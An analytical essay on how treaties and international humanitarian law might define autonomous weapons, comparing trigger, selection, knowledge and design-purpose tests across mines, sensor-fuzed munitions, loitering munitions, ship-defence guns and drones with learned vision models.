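# Whether Knowledge or Mere Triggering Should Define Autonomy in Weapons Law

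## The question and the law behind it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can attack without a person choosing the individual target. Most governments and lawyers would accept this as a starting definition, but they have argued for more than a decade about which weapons it covers.

A mine with a pressure fuse, laid under a road, explodes beneath any sufficient weight. A second weapon, a drone, circles over ten square kilometres of countryside, runs its camera images through a vision model trained on pictures of tanks, and dives on whatever the model scores highly enough. People deploy both weapons, but nobody picks the particular vehicle or the moment of attack. On one view, that makes both weapons autonomous. Others reply that the mine is not autonomous, because nothing in it picks one target over another. A more demanding view excludes the drone too, because a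 model that matches pixels to a category does not understand what a tank is or why a commander would want it destroyed.

A lawyer needs an answer because, if states agree to ban or restrict autonomous weapons, the definition determines which weapons the treaty covers and so which stocks an army must give up or modify. The University of Queensland's 2020 explainer *Autonomous weapon systems* points out that many weapons already in service are autonomous by some definitions, while by others no such weapon exists or perhaps ever will. The broad American definition includes the automatic guns that have protected warships from missiles for decades. In 2018 China proposed a set of criteria that included the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it had started, and no existing weapon meets them. The explainer adds that some definitions look chosen to support a preferred outcome. That suspicion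 is often fair, but a definition that a government proposed for a self-serving reason could still be the best one available.

### Where states argue about it

The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. It consists of a framework and five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, and its 128 parties include all the major military powers, as Robert in den Bosch, in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, told other UN members in 2025. In den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chairs the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The parties agreed a mandate for informal expert meetings in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the GGE started work in 2017. It decides by consensus, so a single state can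 block a text. The GGE avoids the word "definition" and calls its working description of the systems under discussion a "characterization". In September 2026 it adopted one, along with a set of elements for a possible future instrument. In November, the treaty's Review Conference gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate that instrument, and left open whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) says the group got no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty because major military powers, including the United States and Russia, opposed it, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

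The procedural fight reflects a disagreement about whether existing law is enough. Russia argued at the conference that existing law already governs autonomous technologies. Most participating governments held that the laws of war were not designed with automated targeting decisions in mind.

### The law that already applies

That existing law is international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars are fought, including whom and what a force may attack. It applies to autonomous weapons, however states end up defining them, because they are weapons. Its key concept is the attack, which Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. It is therefore legally an attack when a ship's gun shoots down a missile. The concept is harder to apply when hours or months separate a person's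 last act from the violence, as they may with a drone that searches for targets or a buried mine.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by their nature. Other objects become military objectives through their use, and can stop being so. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war and to promote IHL, gives the example of a civilian bus in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). An enemy may attack the bus while it carries soldiers, but not once it goes back to carrying only civilians. People can also stop being lawful targets, as soldiers do when they are wounded or surrendering. A weapon is unlawful in itself, however carefully a commander means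 to use it, if no one can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as IHL requires.

The proportionality rule applies when the target is lawful but civilians are near it. It forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Because the rule refers to expected harm and anticipated advantage, lawyers judge the decision by what the attacker could foresee. What users know about their weapon is therefore already relevant in law, even without a definition of autonomy.

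The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, to choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong about the target. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study of the duty to verify, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) observes that verification must come before any judgement of proportionality, because proportionality concerns only attacks on military objectives.

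This order causes trouble with an autonomous weapon, and the ICRC and Sari disagree about how the law applies. The ICRC maintains in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that commanders must assess in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active. Before launching the tank-hunting drone, an officer would have to be satisfied that anything in those ten square kilometres that the model might classify as a tank is a lawful target. Sari replies that the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object that the weapon attacks, so nobody can discharge it in full when the weapon is activated. Some of the checking remains to be done once the drone has found a particular vehicle, and at that point there may be no person looking.

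Both readings start from the premise that IHL places duties on people, not machines. The University of Queensland explainer criticises the common claim that autonomous weapons are inherently illegal because they cannot tell civilians from soldiers or weigh proportionality. That claim treats the weapon as if it were a soldier. On the more natural reading, distinction and proportionality bind those who plan and decide on the attack, and they must take into account how the weapon will behave, among other facts. The law therefore requires the person who lays a mine, rather than the mine itself, to know enough about where it lies and what will pass over it.

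Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also obliges states parties to review each new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt, and to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty covers mines as well as drones, but a definition of autonomy can still change how much a state has to review. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), also by Sari, discusses the wording the GGE adopted in September, which covers combinations of weapons and technological components that are "capable" of finding and engaging a target. Read literally, this wording could make a sensor or a piece of analytical software part of a weapon system merely because its output may feed into an attack. Reviewers might then have to examine it too. It is unclear whether the drafters wanted this.

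### Whose knowledge, whose intent

Much of the argument about definitions depends on the words "knowledge" and "intent", which people use in several senses without saying which they mean.

Knowledge may belong to the machine or to its user. The drone knows what it is attacking if it recognises the vehicle as a tank, whatever recognition amounts to in software of that kind. The officer knows if he or she understands what the weapon will hit. Either kind of knowledge can be present without the other. Suppose engineers bury the mine on a fenced track that only enemy tanks use, and sentries keep everyone else away. The engineers know what the mine will destroy, but the mine detects only weight. Now suppose the drone's model identifies tanks more reliably than any human gunner. The officer who launched it still does not know which tank it will hit, or where, or when. The ICRC is describing the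 user's ignorance when it writes that autonomous weapons do not allow the user "to choose, or even know, the specific target".

A user's knowledge of a target can also be more or less detailed, and a strike in Ukraine shows how this can affect a weapon's classification. Asia Times, citing *The New York Times*, reports that a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, killing three civilians. Its operators had programmed it to fly to the station. On the approach, an AI system chose the precise point to strike, probably the propane tanks, which it was able to recognise. The operators knew the drone would hit the station, but apparently not which part. Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon is not autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that a person has already defined, so this drone's classification depends on whether the target was the station or the tanks.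 A definition based on the user's knowledge cannot settle the matter unless it specifies how detailed that knowledge must be.

Intent could refer to the intent of at least three parties: the weapon's designer, the weapon itself or the attacker. Some official definitions refer to what the designer intended the weapon to do. The US Department of Defense, in a directive that Sari quotes, calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. A missile of that type that malfunctions and homes in on something else still seems to be semi-autonomous under this definition, because it wasn't designed to do that. People also sometimes speak of a weapon as having its own aims or understanding its commander's. The attacker's purpose matters a great deal when a court has to decide whether a killing was a crime.

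Whether a weapon was "intended" to hit a target depends on whose intention is meant. Suppose a manufacturer builds a mine to stop tanks, and a soldier buries it on a bus route to kill the passengers, which it does. The manufacturer did not intend the mine to hit the bus, but the soldier did, and it is unclear what it would mean for the mine itself to intend it.

### Five tests

These distinctions yield five candidate tests for the law. Under the trigger test, a weapon is autonomous if its surroundings, rather than a person, set off the attack. The machine-selection test is stricter and counts a weapon as autonomous only if it picks its target from among possible ones. The machine-understanding test is stricter still and requires the weapon to understand its situation or its commander's intent. Under the user-knowledge test, a weapon is autonomous, whatever its mechanism, if its users have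 not themselves determined what it will strike, and in some versions when and where. Under the design-purpose test, a rule covers a weapon only if the makers designed it to behave as the rule describes.

The design-purpose test differs from the other four because a drafter could combine it with any of them. For example, "designed to select its own targets" is narrower than "selects its own targets". All five tests have to be checked against the same small set of weapons: the mine, the drone, and a few systems already in service that fall between them, such as ship-defence guns and munitions that home in on radar. A test that seems obviously right for the drone can give a strange result for the mine, and a drafter who considers only one of them will not notice.

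### A wide definition need not mean a wide ban

A definition sets the scope of a treaty, and separate rules determine what happens to the weapons within that scope. A weapon can therefore meet the definition without being outlawed.

The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons is about as broad as any in the debate and includes mines, yet an advocacy paper from the ICRC (2026) states that "the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons". The organisation wants to prohibit weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and weapons designed or used to target human beings directly. For all others it asks for limits, for example on the types of target, on how long and over what area the weapon operates, and on its use where civilians are present.

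The Geneva drafts have the same structure. In den Bosch's text kept the characterization in one part and the prohibitions and regulations in another. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) included a bracketed phrase that offered the characterization only "for the purpose of these elements of an instrument". The ICRC, commenting on the July 2026 draft, called the characterization the foundation for all the provisions that follow and urged states not to narrow it. It then proposed two additions, each much narrower than the characterization. One would prohibit weapons that are set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile (the set of sensor readings that will cause the weapon to attack) represents people. The other would restrict all remaining systems to targets that are military objectives by nature.

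The two opening weapons show the difference between scope and rule under these proposals. If both fall within the definition, the drone, which hunts tanks, could stay lawful as long as it is predictable enough and its users respect the other limits. The first proposal would ban the mine if a footstep could set it off. If only a heavy vehicle could, the mine would escape that ban but conflict with the second proposal, because a loaded lorry would trigger it just as a tank would.

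States with large arsenals still have some reason to care about the scope of the definition itself. In den Bosch lists the inclusion or exclusion of existing defensive systems among the controversial points in the GGE's discussions. Once the definition includes a weapon, any general restriction covers it unless someone negotiates an exception, and restrictions can become stricter over time. The ICRC recalls with approval that states first restricted mines and later banned anti-personnel mines entirely. A government that keeps ship-defence guns may not want to accept a first restriction on them, even if nobody now proposes to ban them.

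A narrow definition has the opposite drawback. In principle, a treaty with a narrow definition and a total ban could outlaw exactly the same weapons as one with a broad definition and a selective ban. But the broad definition would also allow the treaty to limit where, when and against what an army may use the weapons it doesn't ban, while the narrow one would leave those weapons subject only to existing IHL.

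## How a weapon turns a sensor signal into an attack

Described abstractly enough, the mine under the road and the drone that searches for tanks work in the same way. A sensor produces a reading, a mechanism or a computer turns the reading into a score, and the weapon attacks if the score is high enough:

attack if f(x) > t

Here x is the sensor input, f is the scoring rule that turns the input into a single number, and t is the threshold. In the mine, x is the force on the pressure plate, and the score is that force. In the drone, x is a camera image and f is the vision model. The formula leaves out who chose the rule and the threshold, how long the weapon goes on applying them, and over what area. Those facts vary greatly between weapons and do not correlate with how complicated f is. Eight examples cover most of the range.

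### Mines

The TM-62M, a Soviet-era anti-vehicle mine, was the mine found most often in Ukraine in the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion, according to Human Rights Watch (2022). Its usual fuze responds only to pressure. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002) gives the firing load as 150 to 550 kilograms. A load of 300 kilograms therefore might or might not set off a particular mine, but a tank or a loaded lorry certainly would.

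The soldier who buries the mine chooses its location, but the fuze's designers have already set the threshold that triggers it. The mine covers an area about as wide as itself. It has no listed self-destruct mechanism, so it can stay live until something drives over it or somebody clears it. In mid-May 2022, a farm worker's tractor hit a mine while he was ploughing a field near Kharkiv that Russian troops had left in late March. A deminer found two more TM-62s a hundred metres away. Human Rights Watch knew of at least ten reports of tractors setting off mines in the Kyiv region alone.

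Small changes to a mine's sensor or threshold alter which objects it attacks. The Brazilian AE T1 is an anti-vehicle mine, but it fires at 60 to 140 kilograms, so many adults could set it off by stepping on it. The Yugoslav TMRP-6 needs at least 150 kilograms on its pressure plate. With a tilt rod, an upright stick that a passing vehicle pushes over, it needs only 1.5 kilograms.

A naval influence mine fires without contact when a ship disturbs the water or the magnetic field around it. *Mine Components*, a US Navy training text, explains that in the magnetic version, a steel ship changes the earth's magnetic field near the mine, which induces a current in a coil. The current is proportional to how fast the field changes, and when it reaches a set level, a relay closes the firing circuit. Here f is a rate of change, so a ship that passes slowly may produce a lower score than the same ship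 at full speed.

Other influence mines use a microphone that picks up propellers and machinery, or a gauge that measures the drop in water pressure beneath a large ship. Navies pair the pressure gauge with a magnetic sensor, which makes the mine very hard to sweep. Both conditions together still fit the formula. If m is the coil current, p the pressure drop, and t₁ and t₂ their thresholds, the mine fires when the smaller of m/t₁ and p/t₂ exceeds 1. The input can also include past events. Vernon Link describes a ship-count mechanism that keeps a mine from firing until a certain number of ships have passed.

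Newer influence mines have more elaborate rules. The Quickstrike mines that American aircraft drop in shallow water can carry a programmable detection device. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists separate algorithms in the device for fast patrol boats, diesel-electric submarines and large ships. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Sechan to improve target-detection and fire-control for Navy's underwater mines* reports that the contractor's work on the device includes signal processing to distinguish valid targets from countermeasures that imitate them. Engineers write these algorithms, and the people who plan a minefield choose the settings and the location. A clock delays arming for between eight minutes and ten days, and some mines have a second clock that disables them after a chosen period.

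An encapsulated torpedo mine reaches much further. The American CAPTOR, which entered service in 1979, was a capsule anchored in deep water with a homing torpedo inside. It held what Military Periscope calls a "threat analyzer and acoustic signature library". It ignored surface craft and friendly submarines, according to *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*, a page by the VP-4 Association, a group of US Navy patrol squadron veterans. In a US Navy patent for this type of weapon, *Encapsulated torpedo mine weapon system*, equipment on the casing first listens passively. When it detects something, an active transducer sends out pulses to classify the object. If the object is classified as a target, the casing opens and the torpedo swims out.

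CAPTOR's f thus compared a received sound with stored ones, which people had to record and label before the mine was laid. The torpedo could run 8,000 yards (about 7.3 kilometres), which takes eight and a half minutes at the listed speed of 28 knots. A circle with that distance as its radius covers nearly 170 square kilometres. After release, the torpedo's seeker applied a second rule, so the torpedo could find a different object from the one the casing had classified. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) notes that the United States has retired such mines, but that Russia and China had a comparable one, the PMK-2, in service at the time of writing.

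### Munitions that search for seconds or for hours

BONUS is an artillery shell that carries two sensor-fuzed submunitions, small warheads that scan for a vehicle as they fall. A gun can fire it up to 35 kilometres, according to BAE Systems, one of its makers. The shell releases the submunitions above the target area, and they spread small wings and spin as they descend. Each has infrared sensors and, in the later version, a laser that measures the shape of objects below. Defense Update's *BONUS Artillery Launched Precision Guided Munitions* explains that combining heat signature and profile distinguishes working vehicles from burning wrecks and decoys. When both match a target, the submunition fires a metal slug down through the vehicle's roof.

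The BONUS submunition has just under four seconds to search a small area. According to NDIA's *155 BONUS* (2002), a set of slides from the manufacturer, it starts scanning at a height of 175 metres and falls at 45 metres a second. It spins fifteen times a second, so it drops three metres per turn. The circle that its sensor traces on the ground starts with a radius of 100 metres, which shrinks by about 1.7 metres per turn. A tank is wider than that, so the scan should cross any tank within the initial circle, an area of roughly 32,000 square metres. The manufacturer wrote the rule for matching targets, and the gunners choose where and when the submunition applies it.

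An American equivalent, the CBU-105 bomb, releases forty such warheads, called Skeets. They too combine a laser with an infrared sensor, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CBU-105 SFW*. Jenzen-Jones, an arms specialist, writes that a Skeet destroys itself if it finds no valid target within eight seconds. Scharre and Horowitz argue that because the search is so brief, such a weapon is useless unless whoever launches it already knows that a particular group of vehicles is there.

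Russia's PTKM-1R mine uses the same mechanism. It sits on the ground and detects the vibration and heat of vehicles 200 to 300 metres away. It then launches a sensor-fuzed submunition into the air, which scans for the vehicle and fires down on it. The soldier who placed the mine may have left by then, so the search can happen without anyone knowing of a vehicle nearby. Even if the sensor and matching rule were identical to those in an artillery shell, the user's position would be quite different.

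The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Its seeker receives radar transmissions, and it attacks any radar that meets its criteria. Scharre and Horowitz calculate from its range of 500 kilometres and top speed of 185 kilometres an hour that it can fly for at least 2.7 hours. They compare it with the American HARM, an anti-radar missile that stays in the air for about four and a half minutes and is therefore useful only against a radar the crew has already located. They add that a loitering munition's sensor and algorithm may be no more sophisticated than those of an ordinary guided missile.

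The Harpy's actual criteria are not public, so this example of a hand-written radar signature uses invented numbers. Radars differ in the frequency they transmit on, the length of each pulse and the interval between pulses. Suppose an engineer sets limits of 2.9 to 3.1 gigahertz for the frequency, 1 to 2 microseconds for the pulse length and 1.0 to 1.2 milliseconds for the interval. Let f be the number of measurements that fall within their limits, and let t be 2.5, so that the weapon attacks only if all three match. Anyone who reads this rule can see that it covers an air-defence radar of the intended type, and also a civilian airport radar that happens to transmit within the same limits.

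### A ship's gun and two drones

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy and others mount on ships as a last defence against missiles. Its firing rule is based on an object's motion. The radar measures the object's position and velocity, and the gun's computer can use these to estimate whether the object will hit the ship. In a simplified rule of this type, let r be the object's position relative to the ship and v its relative velocity. If the object keeps to a straight course, it will pass the ship at a distance of |r × v| / |v|. The gun fires if the object is approaching, that distance is small, and the speed is within set limits. The simplified rule does not include a test for whether the object is a missile, so a friendly aircraft flying fast towards the ship could satisfy it.

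Engineers write such a rule long before the ship sails, and the crew turns on the automatic mode. The gun has a short range, but it moves with the ship, and the crew can leave it on for as long as they choose. The attack takes seconds. Scharre and Horowitz explain that operators of defensive systems of this kind can watch the system and shut it down, but may be too slow to prevent a particular wrong engagement.

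Small attack drones normally fly under the control of an operator who watches their video by radio. Jamming tends to cut this link near the target, so some drones can finish the attack without it. The operator marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software locks on to it, steering the drone to keep the vehicle in the centre of the picture. To do this, the software stores an image of the vehicle, compares it with many patches of each new video frame and follows the most similar patch. If the highest similarity score falls below a threshold, the drone loses its lock. The developer wrote the scoring function and set the threshold, but the operator supplied the image to match, usually seconds before impact, and the software searches only within the camera's view. The principle is much older than drones. In the Second World War, a German submarine aimed its Wren torpedo at a particular ship,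 and after 400 metres two underwater microphones began to steer the torpedo towards the noise of the propeller.

The Russian drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia differed from this in that no operator had marked the propane tanks on a screen. If the software recognised them, it used something its developers had put in beforehand.

The drone that searches ten square kilometres for tanks extends this to the whole flight. Designers had the idea long ago for LOCAAS, an experimental American loitering munition that was meant to find tanks but never entered service. The learned perception model, software that recognises objects by a rule fitted to example data, is newer. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels gives the model 1,228,800 numbers as input. The model passes them through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the results and applies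 a simple non-linear step, such as setting negative values to zero. The output is a score for "tank" at each of many positions in the image. Small detectors that can run on a drone's own computer have a few million weights, and larger ones have tens of millions.

Training sets those weights, which are the model's parameters, automatically. Developers first collect images, and people mark the tanks in them. Training then starts from more or less arbitrary parameters, runs the images through the model, measures how far the scores are from the labels and adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. In symbols, training looks for parameters θ that make the total of L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) small, where xᵢ is an example image, yᵢ its label and L a measure of the error. Nobody specifies that a tank has a turret or tracks, so if every tank in the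 training images stood on sand, the model might use the sand to identify tanks.

Several groups of people still make the important choices about such a drone. The developers choose the training images and design the network, and annotators decide what counts as a tank. Someone also chooses the threshold t. With a higher threshold, the drone attacks fewer things that are not tanks but misses more tanks. The unit that launches the drone chooses the area and the time.

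### What changes as the rule grows

The table sets out what f measures in each weapon, what it compares, and one mistake that a careful person could foresee before launch.

| Weapon | What f measures | What it compares | A foreseeable mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | One force | The force with a fixed load | Tractor or loaded lorry |
| Influence mine | Changes in magnetism, sound or pressure | The signal with set levels or with a few ship types | Merchant ship of similar size |
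| CAPTOR | Likeness to stored sounds | One contact with a library of signatures | Submarine that the library lacks |
| Sensor-fuzed submunition | Heat and shape | Each object under the scan with one profile | Civilian vehicle with a similar profile |
| Harpy | Radar pulse characteristics | Each transmission with set limits | Civilian radar within the limits |
| Phalanx | Speed and course | Each radar track with set limits | Friendly aircraft flying at the ship |
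| Drone with a lock | Likeness to a marked image | Patches of one video frame with each other | Similar vehicle passing close by |
| Drone with a learned model | Output of a trained network | Thousands of image regions with each other and with t | Vehicles of a type that testing showed it confuses with tanks |

The pressure mine's firing condition can be written in one line. The radar rule takes a short paragraph, and CAPTOR needed a library, but an acoustics specialist could explain each entry. The learned model's parameters are in a file, and anyone with the file can print them, so the usual complaint that such models cannot be inspected is a little too strong. But a commander needs to know which vehicles the model would attack, and reading the parameters reveals almost nothing about that, because no single number stands for anything like "turret".

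The boundary between hand-written and learned rules is also not sharp, because engineers fit hand-written rules to data too. The U.S. Navy uses "modeling and analysis" to develop optimised settings and firing algorithms for its Quickstrike mines. Holmes, in *Exploitation of a ship's magnetic field signatures*, offers a strategy for finding the best threshold for a magnetic mine. Choosing a threshold from recorded ship passages is a simple form of statistical fitting. But the engineer knows that the threshold represents a certain rate of change in a magnetic field, and can work out by hand the effect of doubling it. With ten million parameters, the engineer no longer knows what each number means and cannot work out by hand the effect of changing it.

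The number of alternatives also grows along the line, though not smoothly. A weapon can compare each target with a standard, or it can compare targets with one another. A Harpy compares each radar with a standard and attacks any that meets it. BAE Systems similarly describes BONUS as attacking as soon as it locates a target. Neither weapon, as described, compares one suitable target with another. A drone that scores every region of an image and flies at the highest-scoring one does rank its candidates, and so does software that only holds a lock. Ranking does not require a learned model. An engineer could use hand-written rules to program an anti-radar weapon to collect signals for ten minutes and then attack the source of the strongest one.

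The simpler a weapon's rule, the easier it is to foresee its errors. A soldier can say in advance what kinds of things will set off a TM-62M, and a radar engineer can look up which civilian radars fall within the seeker's limits. For the learned model, people rely mainly on tests with sample images. These tests reveal mistakes only on images like those in the sample, and the model may behave differently under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those of training. The learned model is not necessarily less accurate than the simpler weapons. The mine's mistakes are predictable, but it makes them every time, as it did with the farmers around Kyiv. A drone with a good model might pass over a hundred tractors without hitting any, but its users would still find it harder to predict which tractor it would hit if it ever did hit one.

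The length of a search and the area it covers affect the outcome under any matching rule. Suppose a rule has a probability p of 1 in 10,000 of falsely matching each harmless object. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N harmless objects is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A submunition that scans 100 harmless objects then has about a 1 per cent chance of a false match, while a loitering weapon that scans 10,000 with the same rule has about a 63 per cent chance. In practice the errors may not be independent, because a rule that mistakes one lorry for a tank is likely to mistake others of the same model too. The chance of harm then depends heavily on whether that model is common in the area, which the people who choose the area may be able to find out.

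### Fixed before launch

Descriptions of weapons often use "pre-programmed" to distinguish the simple and predictable ones. Scharre and Horowitz apply it to ship-defence systems and to loitering munitions such as the Harpy, whose rules people wrote in advance. In one sense, the word fits the drone's learned model as well as it fits the mine's fuze, because developers can freeze the model after training. They copy its parameters to the drone and don't change them afterwards. Both f and t then stay the same during the flight, and the same image produces the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers.

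People who call a weapon pre-programmed usually also mean that somebody knew what the program would do. The mine and the drone do differ in this respect. The mine's input is a single number, so a tester can learn its response to loads up to 600 kilograms by trying every tenth kilogram, which takes 61 trials, or somewhat more to allow for variation between fuzes. If each of the 1,228,800 numbers in the drone's image can take 256 values, there are 256^1,228,800 possible images, a figure with nearly three million digits. Almost all of them are meaningless noise, but there are still far too many realistic ones to list, because they vary in the vehicle, the light, the angle and the trees that partly hide it. The model has a determinate response to each image, but nobody has computed them all.

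Scharre and Horowitz also describe a common way of classifying machines by complexity. A device with a simple mechanical response, such as a mine, is "automatic", and a more complex one that follows rules is "automated". Some people reserve "autonomous" for a machine that directs itself, learns, or shows emergent behaviour "not directly predictable from an inspection of its code". The frozen drone doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because nobody can predict its behaviour from its code, yet it has stopped learning and follows a fixed rule.

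People can also change a weapon's rule after deploying it, without the weapon learning anything. The US Navy's planned successor to CAPTOR, the Encapsulated Effector, includes a remote control that would let operators switch the mines on or off or change their targeting parameters. This means f and t are no longer fixed at launch, but a person decides on each change and can know what it is.

In a system that keeps learning in use, the parameters change without such a decision. After each new experience the software adjusts them again, roughly as it did in training:

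θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − η·gₙ

Here θₙ stands for the parameters after n adjustments, gₙ is the direction in which the latest error would grow fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Two drones that leave the factory with identical software will then differ after a week in different places. A test before deployment applies to θ₀, but an attack depends on θ at the time. An enemy who understands the process might feed the system misleading examples, such as decoys that teach it to ignore real tanks.

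China's proposed criteria of 2018 included something close to this. They required that a device be able to learn by interacting with its environment and to expand its functions "in a way exceeding human expectations", as quoted in the University of Queensland explainer. A drone that destroys itself in its only attack has little opportunity to learn this way, because it gets no feedback on whether its decision was correct. An army can get much of the same benefit by collecting video from many flights, retraining the model at a base and loading the new version on to the next batch. Each drone then flies with a fixed model, but the batch a unit launches in June may behave differently from the one testers examined in March.

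Learning in use can also be very modest. Many programs that hold a lock update their stored image as the target turns or the light changes, for example by a running average:

new image = (1 − η) × old image + η × latest view

This is continuing adaptation in the plain sense, although an operator chose the target and the process lasts only a few seconds. It can also fail in a way that a fixed image would not, because if a tree gradually hides the tank, the average includes more and more of the tree, and the drone may end up firmly locked onto the tree.

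## Definitions under which a trigger is enough

The trigger test counts a weapon as autonomous if its surroundings, rather than a person on the attacking side, set off the attack. A victim who steps on a mine is part of those surroundings. Governments regulated weapons set off by their victims long before anyone called a weapon autonomous. According to the ICRC's guide to the 1997 mine ban treaty, somebody has to aim and fire most weapons of war, whereas an anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, handles it or catches a tripwire. The treaties on mines therefore define a weapon by what makes it go off, which brings them closer to the trigger test than any other existing law.

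### Mines and cluster munitions

The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 covers automatic submarine contact mines, which explode when a hull touches them. It forbids navies to lay unanchored ones unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose. The convention also bans laying contact mines off an enemy's coast for the sole purpose of intercepting merchant ships. Because the drafters named only contact as a trigger, the literal wording does not cover the magnetic and acoustic mines that navies developed later.

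The CCW's Protocol II of 1980 defines land mines more broadly, as munitions designed to explode through "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person or vehicle. A pressure plate responds to contact, and a magnetic or vibration sensor to proximity or presence, so the definition can cover new sensors. States amended the protocol in 1996, and the ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons lists fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active among the new requirements. It also notes that, under the amended protocol, several rules that normally govern attacks apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. The ICRC applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons generally and considers the attack to begin when a person activates the weapon.

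The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. It defines them as mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It does not ban anti-vehicle mines such as the TM-62M.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions of less than 20 kilograms each. Under the text that the United Nations publishes, a munition escapes the ban if it has five characteristics, whose stated purpose is to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the danger from unexploded submunitions:

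1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each of them weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each "is designed to detect and engage a single target object".
4. Each has an electronic mechanism that makes it destroy itself.
5. Each also has an electronic feature that deactivates it, for instance because a battery runs down.

A munition must meet all five conditions. BONUS, the artillery shell with two sensor-fuzed submunitions, meets the first. The CBU-105 bomb releases forty warheads, so it fails the first condition however well their sensors work. The ICRC's paper cites legal commentators who infer from the word "object" that the drafters had in mind weapons used against vehicles and equipment, not people.

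A sensor thus helps bring a weapon under the Ottawa ban but helps exempt one from the cluster munitions ban, because the sensor replaces something different in each case. A mine's fuze replaces a soldier who could have looked at the person approaching, and it may remain active for years. The submunition's sensor replaces many small bombs scattered over a whole field, and it works for a few seconds. The trigger test puts both weapons in the same class, so we cannot tell from it alone which is more dangerous to civilians.

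### Whether design or effect decides

The words "designed to" look like a design-purpose test, under which a rule covers a weapon only if its makers meant it to behave as the rule describes. Parties to the Ottawa Convention have disagreed about this since the treaty's early years, because a person can easily set off some anti-vehicle mines, such as the Yugoslav TMRP-6, whose tilt rod gives way to a light push. Slovenia, which had 8,228 of these mines, said that according to the manual a person could not activate them, since they worked primarily by pressure. Troops were to add the rod only in exceptional cases, when they expected tanks.

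The makers of the TMRP-6 mine with a tilt rod wanted it to attack only vehicles, but a person who walks into the rod will also set it off. A definition based on purpose would make it an anti-vehicle mine, while one based on effect would make it an anti-personnel mine because people can set it off.

The ICRC's *"Anti-vehicle" mines with sensitive fuses* (2005) lists 17 states that considered such mines covered by the convention, though one of them, Croatia, had said only that it was ready to discuss the matter. The CCW's 1996 protocol defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. Norway argued that the negotiators in Oslo left out "primarily" so that the ban would cover mines that merely functioned that way. New Zealand conceded that the opposing view might fit the literal text, but warned that it would let a state lay excessively sensitive mines and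 then say they were for vehicles. The ICRC added that it would be absurd to forbid killing a person with a small charge and allow it with a much larger one.

Seven states disagreed, or did not want to settle the question under this treaty. Britain accepted that the convention bans any mine designed even partly to be detonated by a person. But it denied that "designed to" means "capable of", a reading that would risk covering all mines, and perhaps all munitions, that a person could detonate in some rare circumstance. France held that defining a weapon by its effects rather than its design was contrary to the law of armed conflict. Germany, Japan and Sweden preferred to deal with sensitive fuzes in the CCW, where states outside the Ottawa Convention would also take part.

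Britain's objection to "capable of" is a good one. An 80-kilogram man who jumps and lands on one foot can briefly press down with a force equal to well over 150 kilograms, so under that wording even a fairly insensitive anti-vehicle mine might count as anti-personnel. The ICRC avoids this result by saying that the convention prohibits any mine a person can "easily" detonate, but that word is not in the treaty. Zambia's law instead counts any mine that goes off under less than 150 kilograms as anti-personnel. That threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but an engineer can test a mine against it.

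The ICRC also maintained that "design" in the treaty does not mean "intent" or the label on the mine. If a person can easily set off a mine, that is because of how it was built. On this reading, "designed to be exploded by" a person means roughly "built so that a person will explode it". An inspector can then settle the matter by examining the fuze, without the manufacturer's files, which is a considerable advantage in a weapons treaty. The reading does stretch the ordinary sense of "designed to", since people easily fall off ladders but nobody would say that ladders are designed to make them fall.

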